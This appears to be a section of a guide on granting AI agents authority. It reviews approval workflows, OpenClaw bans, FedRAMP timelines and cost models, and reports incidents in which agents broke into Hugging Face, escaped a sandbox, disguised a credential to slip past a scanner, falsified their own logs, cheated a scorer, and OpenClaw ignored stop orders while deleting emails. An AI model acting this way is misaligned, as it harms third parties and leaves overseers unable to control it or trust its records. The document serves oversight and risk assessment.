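Results from other surveys are very different because the questions differ. *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports on a survey of 200 leaders commissioned by Caylent, a cloud services company. In that survey, 98% said they would let agents change live systems under specific conditions, which could include almost any safeguard. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* cites an analyst's May survey of 330 IT professionals about AI in networking.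 Of those, 28.5% used AI for autonomous actions, up from the usual 20% or so, and another 60% had AI recommend an action and a person start it. A manager who wants to know what similar companies do should look for the share that allows a particular action today, not the share that might allow it.

### Whether a person should approve every action

Some managers would skip all these levels and have a person approve every action. The case for this is stronger than suppliers of agents tend to admit. Fixify (2026), which sells IT automation, examined 17,929 plans its agents drew up for more than 40 companies between March and June. The companies' analysts declined about a quarter of the actions the agents proposed. They may have declined some out of preference, but without an approval step the agents would have carried out every one of the declined actions.

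The share of proposed actions that analysts rejected fell from 27% to 16% over the period. Fixify says the proposals improved because each decision teaches the system what the team will accept. The analysts may also have grown used to clicking "approve", or the agents may have moved on to easier requests. A company would have to re-examine a sample of approved actions to find out which explanations are right. Even a 16% rejection rate is too high to let the agents act without approval.

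Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its study shows that many experienced users stop approving actions one by one, but it did not compare harm with and without approval. Anthropic also sells the agent, and constant approvals make an agent less attractive to buyers. Shi and DiFranzo's warning about fatigue supports the same argument, but it isn't based on direct measurements either.

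Direct evidence is therefore scarce, but the accounts-payable company can work out how many faulty payments it would have to catch by approving every payment to match a careful check of only the riskiest ones. Approving all 2,000 payments in a week at one minute each takes about 33 hours. In the same time, an employee could spend 20 minutes on each of the 100 riskiest payments. Suppose two payments a week are faulty, and an average of 1.5 of them are among those 100. If the employee catches 90% of the faulty payments in that group, that is 1.35 a week. The one-minute approvals would have to catch more than two thirds of all faulty payments to do as well.

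An employee might manage that in her first week, but probably not in her tenth. The invented faulty payments the company adds to her queue would show her actual rate. If it is above two thirds, the company should keep the one-minute approvals.

Bank changes don't involve this trade-off, because an employee has only three a week to approve. The manager who wants a person to approve every action is right about these changes.

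## How real failures were found and access restored

A rule for narrowing an agent's authority takes effect only once somebody notices a failure. In several real cases, noticing took days or weeks, and in some of those, people saw the first signs and let the agents continue.

### Failures inside Amazon and Meta

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a failure in a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

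The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of its report, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees also described a second incident, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

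Amazon blames a misconfigured role, or set of permissions. In a public rebuttal covered by GeekWire, it said that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reprints Amazon's statement that the failure affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

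Both explanations of the December outage could be true. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon acknowledged in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Those permissions explain how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so instead of repairing it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but judging how much the agent added to the risk would require knowing how often engineers choose deletion in a similar situation.

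The agent's log and any approval requests should show whether someone agreed to the deletion. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore have to choose between the accounts of anonymous employees and that of Amazon, which sells the agent. The interruption lasted 13 hours, but that figure doesn't show how long it took anyone to notice it.

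Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is sensible because a second engineer could have refused the deletion, whether the fault lay with the role or the agent. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that in its retail business, which is separate from AWS, Amazon also required senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

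At Meta, an employee acted on an agent's advice and an incident followed. Limiting an agent's permissions offers little protection in such cases, because the employee acts with their own permissions. For example, the accounts-payable agent cannot approve new bank details, but it could tell an employee that a colleague has already phoned the supplier. If she believed it and approved the change, the approval system would show a valid decision by an authorised person. An investigator would need the agent's messages to find out why she approved it, so the company should log the agent's advice as well as its tool calls.

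### The Australian Medicare portal

When an agent enters another organisation's system, the people who run the agent have to discover what it did and then tell the system's owner. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

That was 84 days after the event. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on when in August it did, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay. The second depends on how quickly a company decides to report what it knows, so a company can set itself a deadline in advance.

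A late warning also makes the owner's investigation harder. If the owner deletes its access logs after 60 days, a warning on day 84 arrives too late to check what the agent did.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolated environments to contain them. The agents got out through a shared internal service meant for installing software, which they also used as a message board.

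OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several occasions on which its staff saw part of the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Training and evaluation runs continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
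| 5 July | After the shared service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had disclosed an attack | It asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and stopped the active ExploitGym runs |
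| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and the two companies compared evidence |

The people who responded on 27 June already knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed or understand its significance when they dealt with the compromise on 5 and 6 July. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found, restored access and let the evaluations resume, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out. Early on 8 July, the agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

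The companies made the connection through an unplanned comparison of records, similar to reconciling a payments log with a bank's records. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack it had suffered. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service and the same outside storage account in its investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) named this exchange as his favourite detail.

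OpenAI made the connection nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and 23 days after its on-call staff let the earlier run continue. The delay was therefore partly a failure to detect and partly a failure to act on signs the company had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported the failure to act.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible but rests on hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The company also now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, the default was to let the run continue unless someone found a reason to stop it. The new rule will cause more unnecessary pauses,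 but these are worth accepting when an agent might be attacking another company.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July, it had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. OpenAI seems not to have had a complete list of what it had to stop. It now decides separately for each kind of work whether models may run again, and under which restrictions.

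### How OpenAI restored access to a paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused an internal model and then restored its access. The model is general-purpose and can work on a problem for very long periods. A small number of people had used it inside the company under monitoring. OpenAI published the post on the same day that it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, but did not say in the post whether the paused model was related to the one that attacked Hugging Face.

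In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but the public benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

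In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised a credential so the scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, even though nobody would have approved the outcome of the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. After a pause, the user decides whether the work may continue, so a tired or impatient user can still approve it without proper review.

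To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a "small set" of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. In the several weeks since it restored limited access, OpenAI had not seen any serious attempt to get around the safeguards succeed.

This is some evidence of improvement, but the post gives neither the number of cases nor the share caught, so a reader can't tell how large the improvement was. If the set had contained 20 serious cases and the monitor had caught them all, its true miss rate could still be almost 14%, by the same calculation as for a pilot with 20 successes. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model may not have repeated the same misbehaviour in each rerun. Because the failures had guided the design of the safeguards, the rerun shows little about how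 the monitor handles a new kind of failure.

Some of the misses also sound worse than "low severity". In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, and failed. In another, it ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. Both caused little harm partly by luck. An organisation that rates such cases by their outcome will underrate the severity of what the agent attempted.

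The finding that weeks passed without a serious incident also depends on the monitor's ability to detect one, and it covers only this model's limited internal use. During some of the same weeks, agents in OpenAI's evaluations were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research runs.

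OpenAI was right to restore only limited access at first. Before widening access, the company could test the monitor on failures that were not used to design it, and publish how many the monitor caught and how often it interrupted harmless work.

### METR's investigation of the agents' records

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

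OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, so the outside investigators could not judge the decision to let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

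The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but an outside auditor of a company's accounts would normally have more freedom than they had.

The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model.

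At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, they chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and a larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

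OpenAI then supplied a much broader set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to a likely author in the set, including 93 to the exact action. With one miss in 100, they could be 95% confident that the set covered whoever wrote at least 95% of the messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that a bit over 90% of the activity was recorded. Any auditor who depends on a company to select the records could use this test with a second source to sample from.

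Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. The agents made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them but doubt that they would have noticed if it had.

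Investigators established that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, even though their reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their task.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own logs. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had interfered with the software that carried out its tool calls, so that the log showed a false result or a command that never ran. Every case they found was a small and obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Their first search for deception had missed this tampering. This is a strong reason to prevent a payments agent from interfering with the program that writes its log.

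OpenAI states in its technical report, published on the same day, that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs or runs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The investigation could not show how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. METR thinks fully investigating such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

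### Comparing the cases

The table covers the four cases in which an agent took the harmful action itself:

| Case | Agent's access | Who noticed, and how late | Records used | Later change in access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: agent reportedly deleted and recreated a live environment | An engineer's role, broader than expected | Unclear. The interruption lasted 13 hours | Amazon's internal report, which is not public | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems |
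| Medicare: agent entered a government portal | Unclear | OpenAI, at least 44 days later. It told the government after 84 days | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hugging Face: agents broke into another company | Isolated test environments with a shared internal service | Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days after it began. OpenAI connected it with its agents after nine | Security alerts, stored files and Hugging Face's own findings | OpenAI blocked the test, shut down the model family and set new conditions for each kind of work |
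| OpenAI's long-running model: posted results publicly and got around a scanner | Limited internal use in a sandbox | OpenAI, during monitored use. The delay is unclear | The model's actions and reasoning | A pause, then limited access with a monitor for whole sequences of actions |

These four cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar failures stayed private or how many risky tasks agents completed without trouble. The cases became public because employees spoke to a newspaper, a victim disclosed an attack or a company chose to publish.

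The delays are also a selected sample. A failure that happened in June and that nobody had found by October cannot appear in the table, so typical delays may be longer than these cases suggest.

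## Quick bans compared with gradual approval

Some organisations forbid a new agent before they know whether it is safe, because a harmful action can go unnoticed for weeks. Many did this with the agent OpenClaw in early 2026. An organisation can announce a ban in one message to staff, but testing an agent and building a record of its work takes months.

### The restrictions on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. It can read email, manage a calendar, organise files and run commands, and users can instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot.

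On 26 January 2026, Jason Grad warned the 20 employees of Massive, his internet-proxy company, to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from work accounts. None of them had installed it yet. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which quotes a Wired report, gives Grad's policy as "mitigate first, investigate second". On 29 January, an employee of the software company Valere posted about OpenClaw in a chat channel for new tools, and the company's president quickly replied that it was strictly off limits.

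*AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that the Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told their staff about similar restrictions by 8 February. A Meta executive told Wired anonymously that he had warned his team that anyone who ran OpenClaw on a normal work laptop could be dismissed. He described only his own team, so his account does not show that Meta banned the agent across the company.

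Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw in March. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reports that some notices banned it from office computers and from personal phones on the company's network. Others only required approval before use. Some staff also had to report existing installations so their organisation could check and possibly remove them.

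The reasons given for most of these decisions were what the agent might do, not harm it had already done at that organisation. Kakao wanted to protect its information, and the Meta executive thought the agent's unpredictability could lead to a privacy breach. Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, said the agent could use a developer's machine to get into the company's cloud services and reach clients' code and credit card details. He also described it as "pretty good at cleaning up some of its actions", which would make records on the same machine poor evidence afterwards.

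Some outside evidence of OpenClaw's risks already existed. Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* mentions reports of exposed access keys and prompt injections that extracted personal and financial information. China's industry ministry had warned on 5 February that a badly configured OpenClaw could let attackers in, and Microsoft's AI safety team considered it too vulnerable for business use.

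The evidence was stronger by 20 March, when *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works. Now enterprises need a security strategy* (Sergey, 2026) summarised it. An independent researcher had found 42,665 copies of OpenClaw exposed on the public internet, and 93.4% of them had a weakness that let outsiders bypass the login. The count excluded copies that were not exposed, so the share for all users was probably lower. More than 800 add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace, roughly a fifth of the total, were malicious. Sergey writes for Adversa AI, which sells security tests for agents and so gains if companies think agents are both dangerous and worth having.

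OpenClaw could also do damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked it to tidy her inbox. It deleted more than 200 emails and ignored her orders to stop, so she had to run to the computer to stop it. Sergey explains that the agent had lost her safety instructions when it condensed its record of the conversation. A limit in the email system, such as a maximum number of deletions per hour, would not have depended on the agent's memory.

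These findings suggest that the companies that acted in January and February were right to be cautious. They do not show that OpenClaw would be unsafe on an isolated machine with few permissions.

### Bans, prior approval and lists of permitted software

The rules differ mainly in what happens to a new tool before anyone at the company has thought about it:

| Rule | Status of a new tool | Example | Main weakness |
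|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Staff may use it until someone forbids it | Valere's ban on OpenClaw | It may miss similar tools |
| Prior approval | Staff may use it once someone agrees | Some of the Chinese notices | A reviewer may be slow, or agree without evidence |
| List of permitted software | Staff may not use it until the company adds it | Computers that run only listed programs | Useful tools stay out if nobody reviews them |

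A ban on a named product can go out of date quickly. Grad's warning of 26 January named Clawdbot, but by 29 January the agent had been renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. By March, MiniMax had launched an agent built on it, MaxClaw, and Nvidia had released a version for businesses, NemoClaw. NemoClaw adds a sandbox that blocks anything the business using it has not allowed, and enforces its rules outside the agent's process so that a compromised agent cannot override them. An employee could reasonably wonder whether a ban on Clawdbot covered any of these. A company can avoid the problem by describing the kind of agent it forbids, for example "any agent that can run commands on a company device".

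A list of permitted software would have blocked OpenClaw from its launch in November, even if nobody in the security team had heard of it. But the company's computers have to enforce the list, and someone has to answer requests to add software. If those requests wait six months, the list in effect bans software that nobody has decided to ban.

Prior approval suits a tool that is safe for some work and dangerous for other work. Each approval should specify the task and the data it covers. If an employee asks to use OpenClaw to sort public conference listings, approval for that task should not extend to the invoice mailbox.

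### What happened after the bans

Valere began testing OpenClaw about a week after banning it. Its research team ran the agent on an employee's old computer to look for flaws and possible fixes. The team advised limiting who could give it orders and putting a password on its control panel before connecting it to the internet. It also warned that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked", for example by an email with instructions to send out files from the user's computer.

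Pistone then gave a team 60 days to find out whether Valere could make the agent secure enough for business, and said the company would drop it if this looked unlikely within a reasonable time. Wired published its report in February, before the 60 days ended, so it does not include Valere's decision.

China's national vulnerability database published security guidance in the same week that the notices were reported. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, the guidance tells users to run the latest official version, grant minimum permissions and limit the agent's exposure to the internet. It also tells them not to install unofficial copies, give the agent an administrator account or switch off log auditing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, planned to begin trials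 of trustworthiness standards for agents in late March. Tom's Hardware does not report that an agent could regain access to government computers by passing these trials.

Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen was consulting on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications. Supporting private development can be consistent with restricting official use, because an agent on a start-up's test machine can access much less than one inside a state bank.

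Kakao's actions were similarly mixed. Digital Today reported that Kakao's developer platform, PlayMCP, now works with OpenClaw, so outside users can connect the agent to services such as Kakao's calendar and maps. This customer product does not mean that Kakao's employees may run OpenClaw on the company's network.

None of these organisations appears to have announced that it has lifted its restrictions. Korea's earlier treatment of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, shows that a ban can at least include a condition for ending it. Asia Business Daily's *From Korean IT Companies to AI Main Ministry* reports that the science ministry ordered a ban in February 2025 until the security and privacy problems were resolved. Approval could follow once DeepSeek proved safe, as it had for ChatGPT. But if the condition has no date attached, nobody has a reason to check whether the problems still exist.

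### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

Companies also ban tools because they distrust the supplier. On 3 July 2026 an insider confirmed that the Chinese technology company Alibaba would ban its staff from using Anthropic's AI tools starting on 10 July. According to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026), Alibaba had put the coding agent Claude Code on its list of high-risk software because of possible backdoors (hidden ways into a system). Anthropic had acknowledged embedding hidden code to track certain users. Staff had to uninstall Anthropic's products and switch to Alibaba's own assistant, Qoder.

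Anthropic and Alibaba were already in a dispute. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of running more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The alleged purpose was distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited Chinese companies from using its models, according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Blocks Staff From Using Anthropic AI Amid Security Concerns* (2026).

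An insider told the news service Yicai that Alibaba had made a "comprehensive assessment" before the ban, according to *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* (Chen, 2026). Alibaba does not appear to have published the assessment, so outsiders cannot judge whether it found a backdoor. Code that tracks users is not necessarily a backdoor, but hidden tracking is a good reason to trust a supplier less.

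A performance test could not resolve this kind of concern, because Claude Code might complete every task in a trial correctly and still contain code its users did not know about. An update could add more, so Alibaba would need an independent inspection of each version. Even then, its staff would still be sending their prompts to a company that accuses Alibaba of copying its product. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to prefer Qoder. The ban is therefore not evidence of how well Claude Code works, though other companies could reasonably ask Anthropic what the hidden code recorded.

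### How long government approval takes

Some of the best public figures on approval times come from FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledges that at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, its final authorisations were taking more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. A new provider needed an agency to sponsor it and could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

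Reviews then became much faster. GSA (2025), the agency that runs FedRAMP, put the review time at about five weeks in August 2025. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said the average was under 30 days by the end of September and remained there early in 2026 (Federal News Network, *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort*, 2026). At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 of FedRAMP's more than 80 staff were working on assessments, and Waterman moved almost all the staff to that work.

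FedRAMP also made its reviews less demanding in one respect when it stopped trying to eliminate all risk and concentrated on whether agencies had the information to judge the risk themselves. A company that wants faster approvals could do the same, provided the people who receive the information have time to read it.

FedRAMP has also introduced FedRAMP 20x, a process in which providers show their security through automated checks and machine-readable evidence instead of hundreds of pages of documents. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) explains that providers no longer need a sponsor. The second pilot began on 18 November 2025 and produced its first authorisations on 6 March 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026).

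The full process opened for Class C, the middle level of assessment, on 31 August 2026, as FedRAMP (2026) had announced in July. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete it. *FedRAMP 20x* (Fitzgerald, 2026) dates that certification to 29 October.

These times cover different parts of the work:

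| What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|
| Final review under the older process, late 2024 | More than a year |
| The same review, from September 2025 | Under 30 days on average |
| Second 20x pilot, from its start to the first authorisations | 108 days |
| Full 20x process for Class C, from its opening to the first certification | 59 days |
| One provider, RegScale, from the start of its audit to authorisation | Six months |

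The last figure, from ExecutiveBiz's *RegScale CISO Discusses FedRAMP 20x*, is closest to what a provider experiences, because it includes more of the work before the final review. The time to the first certification may make the process look faster than it usually is, since well-prepared applicants finish first. In the first 20x pilot, providers submitted 26 complete packages by 18 August 2025. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that staff had completed only 13 reviews when the pilot ended in late September, so an average based on completed reviews leaves out the providers still waiting.

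Each agency still has to decide whether a certified service suits its own use. Fitzgerald quotes FedRAMP's Dan Chandler, who says certification is not a "blanket approval". According to FedTech, most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package as of May 2026. The assessment covers the security of the cloud service, so, as with a SOC 2 report, an agency that wanted an agent to pay its suppliers would still have to test the agent's decisions.

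FedRAMP divides the work of handling updates in a similar way. An industry group complained in 2023 that approval of a significant change often took 4 to 12 months, by which time a supplier might have replaced its model again. FedRAMP is now letting providers notify agencies of such changes instead of requesting approval. This is faster, but an agency notified of a new model has to decide for itself whether to repeat its tests.

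Even the fastest of these reviews takes weeks and starts only after the provider has assembled its evidence, so a company needs some rule for the tool in the meantime.

### The cost of using a tool, banning it or testing it

Suppose a tool would earn a company $2,000 a day. There is a 10% chance that it is unsafe and would cause $50,000 of damage a day. If it is safe, its minor mistakes cost $100 a day. The average daily result of using it immediately is

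2,000 − (0.1 × 50,000 + 0.9 × 100) = −$3,090

Immediate use loses an average of $3,090 a day, even though the tool is probably safe, so a ban is better because it earns nothing and costs nothing. Immediate use would break even only if the chance that the tool is unsafe were about 3.8%.

Now suppose the company can buy a perfect evaluation for $30,000. It uses the tool only if the tool passes, so it has a 90% chance of earning $1,900 a day and a 10% chance of earning nothing. That averages $1,710 a day, which covers the price of the evaluation in about 18 days. Banning the tool without evaluating it would be better for a job that lasts only a week or two.

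No real evaluation is perfect. Let m be the share of unsafe tools that the test misses, and r the share of safe tools that it wrongly rejects. A missed unsafe tool loses $48,000 a day after earnings, so the average daily result is

1,710 × (1 − r) − 4,800 × m

| Unsafe tools missed | Safe tools rejected | Average result per day | Days of use to recover $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $1,710 | 18 |
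| 0% | 10% | $1,539 | 20 |
| 10% | 10% | $1,059 | 29 |
| 20% | 10% | $579 | 52 |
| 40% | 10% | −$381 | Never |

Approving an unsafe tool is much worse than rejecting a safe one. If the test rejects 10% of safe tools, it has to catch at least 68% of unsafe ones to be better than a ban. The company could estimate the test's catch rate by having the evaluators examine some deliberately unsafe configurations without telling them which ones.

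The case against immediate use depends on damage continuing from day to day. Over 250 working days, a perfect evaluation that takes the first 30 days yields 220 × 1,710 − 30,000 = $346,200 on average. If the company starts immediately and stops an unsafe tool after k days, it averages 250 × 1,710 − 4,800 × k dollars, which is more if k is below about 17. A company that can reliably notice the damage within three working weeks would do better, on average, to start immediately.

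Few companies should count on that. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and at least 44 days to discover the intrusion into the Medicare portal. An agent that leaks a customer database does most of its damage on the first day, however soon someone notices. Using an unsafe tool for 17 days would cost $816,000, which could bankrupt a small company even if the average looked good.

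### The case for and against a ban

A ban is most attractive before anyone depends on the tool. Massive's warning barely disrupted its staff's work because none of them had installed OpenClaw. A company can also lift a ban in a minute, but it cannot undo a leak of clients' data.

The main drawback of a ban is that the company learns nothing about the tool. In the example, the chance that the tool is unsafe stays at 10% until somebody tests it or new evidence arrives from outside. If nobody reviews the ban for a year, the company gives up the $346,200 that an evaluation would have produced on average.

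Kim Sunghoon, head of the Korean AI company Upstage, urged caution after using OpenClaw but also wanted people to test and build as much as they could. Sergey makes a commercial argument, citing a software start-up whose agent reportedly books three to five sales meetings a week for about $25 a month in fees. That is one unnamed company's account, and the $25 does not include the cost of securing the agent or correcting its mistakes.

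These objections apply mainly to a ban without an exception for testing. Sergey himself recommends starting in a sandbox with invented data and fake credentials that reveal when an agent tries to misuse them. Valere took a similar approach while its ban on ordinary use continued.

### Whether bans cause unsanctioned use

Sergey also claims that employees are certain to find a way round a ban. As evidence, he cites data from the security company CrowdStrike showing OpenClaw on company computers where nobody had approved it. The data show unsanctioned use, but not that bans cause it, because some of those companies may have had no rule about OpenClaw.

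Some installations may not have been the employees' choice. Sergey describes an attack in which a compromised release of Cline, a coding tool, silently installed OpenClaw on developers' machines. A security team that found one of these copies might wrongly conclude that an employee had ignored the rules.

Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use of OpenClaw kept growing despite widespread warnings. That growth was among users in general, so it does not show whether staff at Naver or Kakao complied. Sergey compares OpenClaw with ChatGPT, which employees tried to use after some companies banned it, but gives no figures.

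Evidence of weak enforcement is easier to find. In Delinea's survey of IT leaders, only about half of the organisations enforced their data-access policies in real time. A ban that exists only as a chat message probably fails to stop some use, but that doesn't mean the ban causes it.

A ban can reduce the use of a tool and still increase the harm it causes. Suppose 100 employees would use a tool openly if the company allowed it, and 20 would use it secretly after a ban. The ban cuts use by 80%, but each secret user may be more dangerous because the security team can monitor and limit the access of open users only. If a secret user is more than five times as likely as an open user to cause a serious incident, the ban increases the overall risk.

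Nobody seems to have measured either effect for OpenClaw. A company could count installations before and after its ban, using detection software that security suppliers already sell. Comparing the change with that at a similar company without a ban would help separate the ban's effect from the general growth in use. The count would miss personal laptops, where an employee determined to avoid the rule would probably run the agent.

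In the meantime, companies can make compliance easier. Alibaba gave its staff another coding assistant, and some of the Chinese notices asked employees to report what they had already installed. People may be less willing to report an installation if they could lose their jobs over it, as at Meta.

### When a temporary ban is the better choice

A temporary ban with a review date protects a company while it gathers evidence. It makes sense when a mistake could be serious, the tool would be useful for long enough to justify an evaluation, and a test could realistically change the decision. The company Valere, for example, banned the OpenClaw agent on the day an employee mentioned it, tested it on an isolated machine about a week later, and set a 60-day limit on the study that followed.

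The accounts-payable company might write: "Until 31 March, nobody may run OpenClaw or a similar agent on company devices or accounts. The security team may test it on an isolated machine with invented invoices and fake credentials. By 31 March, the head of security will approve it for named tasks, reject it, or extend the ban once and record why." If she approves it, the company gives it narrow permissions at first and widens them in stages if it performs well, as with any other agent.

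The rule also has to state what happens if she misses the date. If the ban lapses, staff get an untested tool because the security team was busy. If it continues with no explanation, the review date has no effect. The company could keep the ban in force but refer the overdue decision to the finance director and require the director to explain the delay to the staff who requested the tool.

A review date would have been less useful to Alibaba, unless its view of Anthropic was likely to change by then. For a tool that can do little harm, temporary permission may be better than a temporary ban. FedRAMP's entry level, Class A, is roughly a temporary permission. A provider can enter with a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report, but must begin moving to a higher class within 12 months of getting its first federal customer.

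When evaluators ask for more time, the company can compare the cost of waiting with the value of a better test. In the example, a test that misses 20% of unsafe tools and rejects 10% of safe ones yields $579 a day, so waiting another ten working days would cost about $5,800 plus the price of the extra testing. If the extra work reduced the miss rate to 10%, the company would gain another $480 a day and recover the cost of the delay in about 12 days of use.
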